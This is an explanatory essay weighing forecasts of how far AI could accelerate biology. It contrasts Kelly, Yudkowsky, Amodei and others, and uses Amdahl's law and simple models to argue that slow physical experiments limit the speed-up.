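AI agents can read thousands of trial records in an afternoon, but the cells and patients in experiments respond no faster than before. People who forecast AI's effect on biology disagree mainly about how much this delay matters. Two essays had already set out the opposing positions in 2008.

### Thinkism and the falling apple

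Kevin Kelly uses the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. The inventor Ray Kurzweil hopes to live long enough for smarter-than-human AI to save him from death. In *Thinkism*, on his website The Technium, Kelly imagines that such an AI appears in 2045, and he expects "not much" to happen the next day. The AI couldn't work out why cells age by reading everything scientists have published, because the answer isn't there. Someone would have to do more experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Kelly argues that even physicists who were a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. He accepts that AI will speed up science, but denies that discoveries will be instant.

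He was criticizing a scenario in which an AI solves protein folding within hours, orders some proteins by post and two days later has machines that build themselves. AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of most known proteins, and no such machines followed, so he was right on this point. He goes too far in suggesting that reading can't produce discoveries. Swanson found the link between fish oil and Raynaud's disease in published papers, though researchers still had to run a trial to test it.

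Eliezer Yudkowsky took the opposite view in his story *That Alien Message* (2008). In a world where the average IQ is 140, the stars begin to flicker in a pattern that transmits one bit per second. After several weeks, people have received half a megabyte and worked out that it forms a picture of a world with five dimensions. After two more pictures, each ten years apart, they have a good theory of that world's physics. The senders are slow and rather dim, and humanity outwits them. Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his data efficiently. He claims that a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

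In 2023 a blogger who writes as titotal concluded that the apple example fails, because much simpler explanations fit a few frames. A rough calculation supports this. At 30 frames a second, an apple that starts from rest falls about 5 millimetres between the first two frames and 16 between the next two. The 11-millimetre difference gives its acceleration. General relativity changes Newton's prediction by about one part in a billion at the Earth's surface, or less than a tenth of the width of an atom here. If each pixel covers a millimetre, that change is too small to tell the two theories apart from the video.

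Yudkowsky said only that relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, not at the top, and a mind that worked through all simple theories might well reach it. But a list that contains the right theory among countless wrong ones isn't much use until more data arrive. When a forum user offered a law-finding program as support for the apple claim, Yudkowsky rejected it as "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo", according to *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*. The program's makers had told it to look for constant quantities in a case where some existed. BACON got similar help from whoever chose its columns.

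Yudkowsky also accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from a given amount of data. On average, one bit can rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are. Twenty bits can therefore pick one hypothesis out of about a million equally likely ones. Scientists usually need far more data than that, so a superior mind could still do much better. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, by a pseudonymous computer scientist, also objects to stories in which a superintelligence draws impossible conclusions from almost no input.

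Yudkowsky adds that data unrelated to a question can't help answer it. For example, no reasoner, however good, could tell from a protein's steady level alone how quickly a cell breaks it down. Even the people in the story rely on experiments done by others, which they read about in the aliens' physics papers. The two essays therefore disagree less than they seem to. Better reasoning can get much more out of each experiment, but it can't replace experiments that nobody has done.

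### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei tries to estimate how much biology could still gain from greater intelligence. He assumes an AI system that can control laboratory equipment, runs as millions of copies and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and his forecast covers the first five to ten years after such a system is built.

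He borrows an idea from economics. An air force needs both planes and pilots, so once it runs out of planes, hiring more pilots barely helps. Amodei suggests asking in the same way about returns to intelligence, or how much more a field would achieve if intelligence rose and everything else stayed fixed. He lists five things that limit those returns:

- The outside world has its own speed. Cells, animals and people respond at a certain pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
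- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are so complex or chaotic that nobody can predict them well.
- People impose constraints, such as laws on clinical trials, and are slow to change their habits.
- Physical laws set absolute limits.

Amodei thinks the first three are the main obstacles in biology, and that human constraints matter later, in clinical trials. Many biologists conclude from such obstacles that AI can analyse their data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei replies that he means a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, runs them through robots or human assistants, and invents new methods of measurement. He says the most common misunderstanding of his view is that he means a tool for analysing data. His forecast therefore doesn't support the idea that faster data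 processing would be enough to transform biology.

His argument for a large speed-up starts from the claim that a few discoveries drive most progress. He estimates that there is about one major discovery a year and that together these account for more than half of progress in biology. Most are tools for measuring living things or for changing them precisely, such as gene sequencing, better microscopes and CRISPR. He then gives several reasons to think that a shortage of insight, rather than of time or money, holds such discoveries back:

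- A small number of researchers make them, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck.
- Many could have come years earlier, as with the long delay before anyone used CRISPR to edit genes.
- Successful projects often had little money and looked unpromising.
- Many of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on them at the same time.

He concludes that hundreds of such discoveries are waiting for scientists who are smarter and better at connecting what is already known. Making those connections is again pattern-finding, but across all of biology and combined with experiments. He guesses that powerful AI could make these discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one, because researchers would have to get too many things right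 the first time.

Each of these signs has another explanation. Researchers who have made one major discovery get better laboratories and more assistants, which help them make the next. Some of the delay with CRISPR was due to a lack of data. In 2005 several groups noticed that the DNA between the repeats matched viral DNA, but they could see this only because others had sequenced enough viruses by then. A cleverer biologist in 1990 would have had little to compare that DNA with.

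The step from discoveries to progress also needs an extra assumption. If major discoveries account for half of progress and come ten times as fast, while the other half continues at its old pace, the overall rate is

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times the present one.

A tenfold speedup requires the rest of biology to speed up as well. Amodei says progress there mostly follows from the big discoveries. The history of drug development counts against this, because the number of new drugs developed per dollar fell for decades while several of the tools on his list appeared or became far cheaper.

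Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to show any benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit, a trial needs roughly 16/d<sup>2</sup> patients in each group, where d is the benefit in standard deviations. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs only 25. Amodei cites the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 as an example of an effective product that was approved quickly, in nine months by his count.

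But the vaccine trials were quick partly because so many people were catching COVID-19. Such a trial ends once enough people have fallen ill to compare the groups. A trial of a drug to prevent Alzheimer's disease in healthy 60-year-olds would have to wait years for enough of them to develop it, even if the drug worked perfectly. Amodei similarly concedes, in a note about ageing, that scientists might double the human lifespan within his period without yet being able to tell.

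One of his examples is more ambitious than a compressed century. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year and thinks AI could bring reductions of 95% or more. At that rate, death rates would fall by 87% in a hundred years, and a 95% fall would take about 148 years. He says he didn't use a rigorous method to make his predictions and that they will almost certainly be wrong in the details. In 2026 he kept the same definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) calls a sequel, and again said that the response time of the physical world may limit what such AI can do.

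### Too high or too low

Kelly's argument implies that Amodei's figure is too high. In *The Thinkism Fallacy*, a restatement of that argument on The Technium, Kelly suggests that clever people overrate cleverness because they credit it for their own success. Amodei writes that careful thinkers such as the economist Tyler Cowen and the journalist Matthew Yglesias have raised the concern that data and social obstacles would prevent even superhuman intelligence from adding much, though he doubts that they fully believe it.

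The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a related point about AI itself in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a discussion with Cotra. Developers of self-driving cars have to wait for real traffic to expose their mistakes, and the public may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. Both problems are worse in medicine, where a treatment can fail in ways that show up only after years, and patients have good reason to refuse an untested drug.

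Others find Amodei far too cautious. One commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that his essay seems to assume, without explanation, that AI progress stops at a million copies of a system slightly smarter than the best humans. Another argued that human-like robots alone could speed up experiments at least tenfold, and that tiny machines built molecule by molecule could do much more. Amodei gives a partial answer in his notes. He expects AI to help build better AI, but thinks the effect on science will shrink as other factors become the limit.

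The commenters reply that nobody can rule out a way around those factors if more intellectual labour went into finding one than civilization has ever spent on any subject. Gwern adds in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that small advantages in intelligence can have disproportionately large effects. These are fair reasons not to treat today's obstacles as permanent, but they concern only what might be possible. None of these critics shows how a particular long experiment would be shortened.

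### The part that doesn't get faster

A formula from computing makes the dispute more precise. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that making one part of a job faster helps only as much as that part matters. If a share p of the time can speed up by a factor s, and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s).

Suppose a cook spends 50 minutes chopping and 50 minutes waiting for the oven, so p is 0.5. A machine that chops ten times as fast cuts the total from 100 minutes to 55. One that chops instantly cuts it to 50, so faster chopping can at most halve the total time.

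| Share that can speed up | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

A tenfold speed-up is therefore impossible if more than 10% of the time is fixed, however clever the system that does the rest.

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies this idea to people who work with AI. Liang treats a task as a series of E decisions. A share ν of them are novel, which means that the AI can't reliably guess what the person in charge wants and that person has to spell it out. People also spend time dividing up the work, checking it and correcting mistakes, all of which Liang assumes to grow with the size of the task. Human effort is then

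H = (ν + c) × E,

where c covers the dividing, checking and correcting. If ν is 0.1 and c is 0.05, a task of 1,000 decisions takes 150 units of effort and one of 2,000 takes 300. A better AI lowers the numbers in brackets, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort until both numbers reach zero and people are no longer needed.

In one simulation, 30% of 5,000 decisions were novel. Using a more reliable AI that caught most of its own errors cut human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision. Liang says these simulations only illustrate the model, and the linear growth comes from its assumptions. Growth would no longer be linear if the AI learned enough during a task to need ever fewer instructions.

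The model fits a company designing a product, where the right answer depends on what someone wants, but it fits biology less well. A cancer researcher can state the goal in one sentence and has nothing more to spell out, because the researcher doesn't know the right molecule either. Mathematics already has a counterexample. People only had to state the Erdős problems that GPT-6 Astra solved, and a proof checker checked the solutions. Under Liang's formula, human effort would have grown with the length of the proof.

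Liang considers Amodei's forecast consistent with the model, because a chain of insights that depend on one another would explain why a century of progress in biology would take 5 to 10 years rather than 5 to 10 months. But Liang deliberately leaves out physical experiments, which may well be the larger obstacle in drug development.

### A project in 3.6 months or in 12

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, put the experiments in. They collected 20 reported speed-ups from 16 publications. Current AI systems typically made both thinking and laboratory work about twice as fast. The most impressive results suggested that future systems might speed up thinking by a factor of 100 and physical work by 25. Their formula is a version of Amdahl's:

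total time = compressible time / speed-up + incompressible time.

Their example is a project of 36 months, about the length of a doctorate. It has 24 months of cognitive work, such as reading, planning, analysing and writing, and 12 months of physical work. Of those 12, three are incompressible because cells or animals need them to grow. With the highest speed-ups, the project takes

24/100 + 9/25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months.

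This is a tenfold gain, the same as Amodei's. The three months of waiting grow from 8% of the project's length to 83%. With current systems, the project would still take 19.5 months.

The result depends on the figure of three months, which the researchers chose for the example. If none of the 12 months of physical work could be shortened, as might be the case in a study of ageing mice, the project would take 0.24 + 12 = 12.24 months, a speedup of only about three times. The table varies only the number of months that cannot be shortened, and also shows the results if thinking took no time.

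| Incompressible months | Total months | Speed-up | Total with instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.68 | 21 times | 1.44 |
| 3 | 3.60 | 10 times | 3.36 |
| 6 | 6.48 | 5.6 times | 6.24 |
| 12 | 12.24 | 2.9 times | 12.00 |

Once thinking is 100 times as fast, making it infinitely fast saves only another week, about a quarter of what removing a month of waiting saves.

Some of the reported speed-ups also don't measure what the formula requires. One automated chemistry system did 688 experiments in eight days, which would have taken a person doing two a day almost a year. But the system handled 16 samples in parallel, so much of the gain was in throughput, which doesn't help when each experiment depends on the last. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge this. They also cite a company that claims its automated laboratory produces publishable data in a day instead of three months, a 90-fold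 speed-up, although the time to publication fell only from about two years to one.

The formula also understates the possible gain because it describes how long one project takes, not how many projects a field finishes each year. If AI let biologists run ten times as many projects at once, ten times as many would finish each year, even if each took as long as it does now. This would require many more laboratories, animals and robots. Amodei relies on this kind of parallel work, but it helps less when each project builds on the last. A cure that requires ten successive 36-month projects takes 30 years today. It would take three years if each project had 3 incompressible months, and just over ten if each had 12.

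Hebenstreit's team asked eight senior biomedical researchers to compare these figures with projects they had led themselves. Those projects had taken 72 months on average, of which 52 were cognitive work. Nearly all the researchers thought the highest speed-ups were too optimistic for the core of science: seven of eight for coming up with hypotheses, all seven who rated it for experiment design, and seven of eight for carrying out experiments. They found large gains more plausible for paperwork, such as ethics approval and writing manuscripts. One remarked that taking blood from 200 people takes a certain amount of time, and another that a study of what happens three months after a treatment can't take less than three months.

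All eight also expected the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools to be at least a moderate limit, and six called it major or crucial. Eight people are too few to show what biologists in general think, and experts on how research works now may be poor judges of how it could change. Their doubts about hypotheses look weaker now that AI systems have produced some good ones. Their remarks about blood samples and three-month effects don't depend on any forecast about AI.

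### A century of progress in less than a decade

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a larger estimate in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask readers to imagine that all the progress since 1925, including penicillin, the structure of DNA and genetic engineering, had happened in the ten years after 1925. They think AI will probably compress the next hundred years of progress similarly, and that a century in a decade "may well be an understatement".

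Their argument is about the quantity of thinking. The number of human researchers, adjusted for their effectiveness, grows by at most 4% a year. The cost of running AI models at a given level of ability falls about tenfold each year, and the computing available to run them grows about 2.5-fold. Together these allow 10 × 2.5 = 25 times as many AI researchers each year. If AI and human researchers contributed equally at some point, a year later the AI contribution would be 25 times as large and the human one 1.04 times, so the total would have grown thirteenfold. Even if computing runs into limits within the decade and AI doesn't speed up its own improvement, they expect AI research effort to grow about a hundred-billion-fold in ten years.

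In Hebenstreit's example, if thinking became a hundred billion times as fast and laboratory work still became only 25 times as fast, the project would take 3.36 months instead of 3.6. The forecasts therefore differ because of their assumptions about how research will be done, not how much thinking AI will do. MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that a huge increase in research effort will lead to a huge increase in progress, either because many more projects run at once or because researchers find ways to need fewer slow experiments. Hebenstreit's team assumes today's methods and explicitly excludes replacing experiments with simulations.

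MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress will be less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, such as in drug development. They also expect AI to cause explosive industrial growth, which could supply more laboratories and robots. Their headline figure covers technology as a whole, and mathematics and computer science are likely to gain the most, so it is weak evidence that medicine would speed up as much.

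### Ways to shorten the wait

Biologists have often got rid of delays that looked unavoidable. The bacteria that cause tuberculosis grow so slowly that a laboratory needs weeks to culture enough of them for a diagnosis. Since 2010, a test that copies the bacteria's DNA has given a result in about two hours, without the wait for them to grow. In the example with 12 incompressible months, a method that gave the same answer in one month would cut the project from 12.2 months to about 1.2. Amodei expects AI to invent such methods, for instance by using cells in a dish to learn what now requires a live animal.

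Better planning can also save rounds of experiments. Suppose that exactly one of 1,024 compounds kills a bacterium and that each test takes three weeks. A researcher could mix half of the compounds together, test the mixture, and keep halving the group that contains the right one. This takes ten tests, one after another, or 30 weeks. A cleverer plan gives each compound a number from 0 to 1,023, written as ten binary digits. The researcher then makes ten mixtures, one for each digit position, each containing every compound with a 1 in that position, and tests them all at once. The mixtures that kill the bacterium show which digits of the right compound's number are 1, so the researcher can identify it after three weeks.

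Picking out one of 1,024 possibilities takes at least ten yes-or-no tests, so this plan reaches the limit that Yudkowsky described, though no plan can remove the last three weeks. The plan assumes that the compounds don't interfere with one another and that the tests are always accurate, which is rarely quite true in biology.

The usual way to shorten a medical trial is to measure something that changes sooner than the outcome patients care about. Trials of AIDS drugs became much shorter in the 1990s when researchers began to measure the amount of virus in the blood instead of counting deaths. But such substitutes can mislead. Doctors used to give some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. In 1989 a trial that counted deaths found that patients on two of the drugs died more than twice as often as those on a placebo.

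The surest way to find out whether doctors can trust a shorter test is to run at least one long trial and compare the results. The first drug of a new kind may therefore need a full-length trial, while later ones can use the shorter test. This suggests that the part of biology that can't be sped up will shrink unevenly, and most slowly for diseases that have no good treatment yet, because nobody has been able to show for them that a quick measurement predicts a benefit to patients.

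### Chaos as a limit

Some forecasts would remain out of reach even with excellent data and unlimited computing. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the starting measurement is wrong by δ, the error after a time t is about δ × e<sup>λt</sup>, where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast becomes useless when the error reaches some size Δ, which happens at

t = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

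Better measurements extend a forecast only modestly, because its length grows with the logarithm of their accuracy. If λ is 1 per day, the starting error is 1% and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 50%, the forecast lasts ln 50, or 3.9 days. Making the starting measurement a thousand times as accurate adds ln 1,000, or 6.9 days, for a total of 10.8. Another thousandfold improvement extends the forecast to 17.7 days. For any λ, each thousandfold improvement adds 6.9/λ days.

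Populations can behave this way. In 2008 Elisa Benincà and others reported on plankton kept in a laboratory tank under constant conditions for more than six years. The numbers of each species kept rising and falling, and the researchers could forecast them only 15 to 30 days ahead. Forecast errors grew by roughly 5% a day, so counting the plankton a thousand times as accurately would have extended the forecast by at most about 140 days, and in practice by less, because chance events such as the death of a single cell also add error.

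In much of the body, small errors in a forecast shrink instead of growing. When a healthy person gets slightly too warm, for example, sweating brings their temperature back down. A process can also be chaotic in its details but have a predictable result. The exact paths of the atoms in a folding protein become unpredictable almost immediately, yet most copies of the protein end up in nearly the same shape, which is why AlphaFold can predict that shape without following the paths.

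Treating a disease often doesn't require a long forecast either. Health workers eradicated smallpox without knowing who would catch it next. A continuous glucose monitor measures blood sugar every few minutes, so an insulin pump that uses its readings only has to predict a short way ahead. During ventricular fibrillation, the heart's electrical activity is too disordered to predict ten seconds ahead, but a defibrillator can restore a normal rhythm with a single shock.
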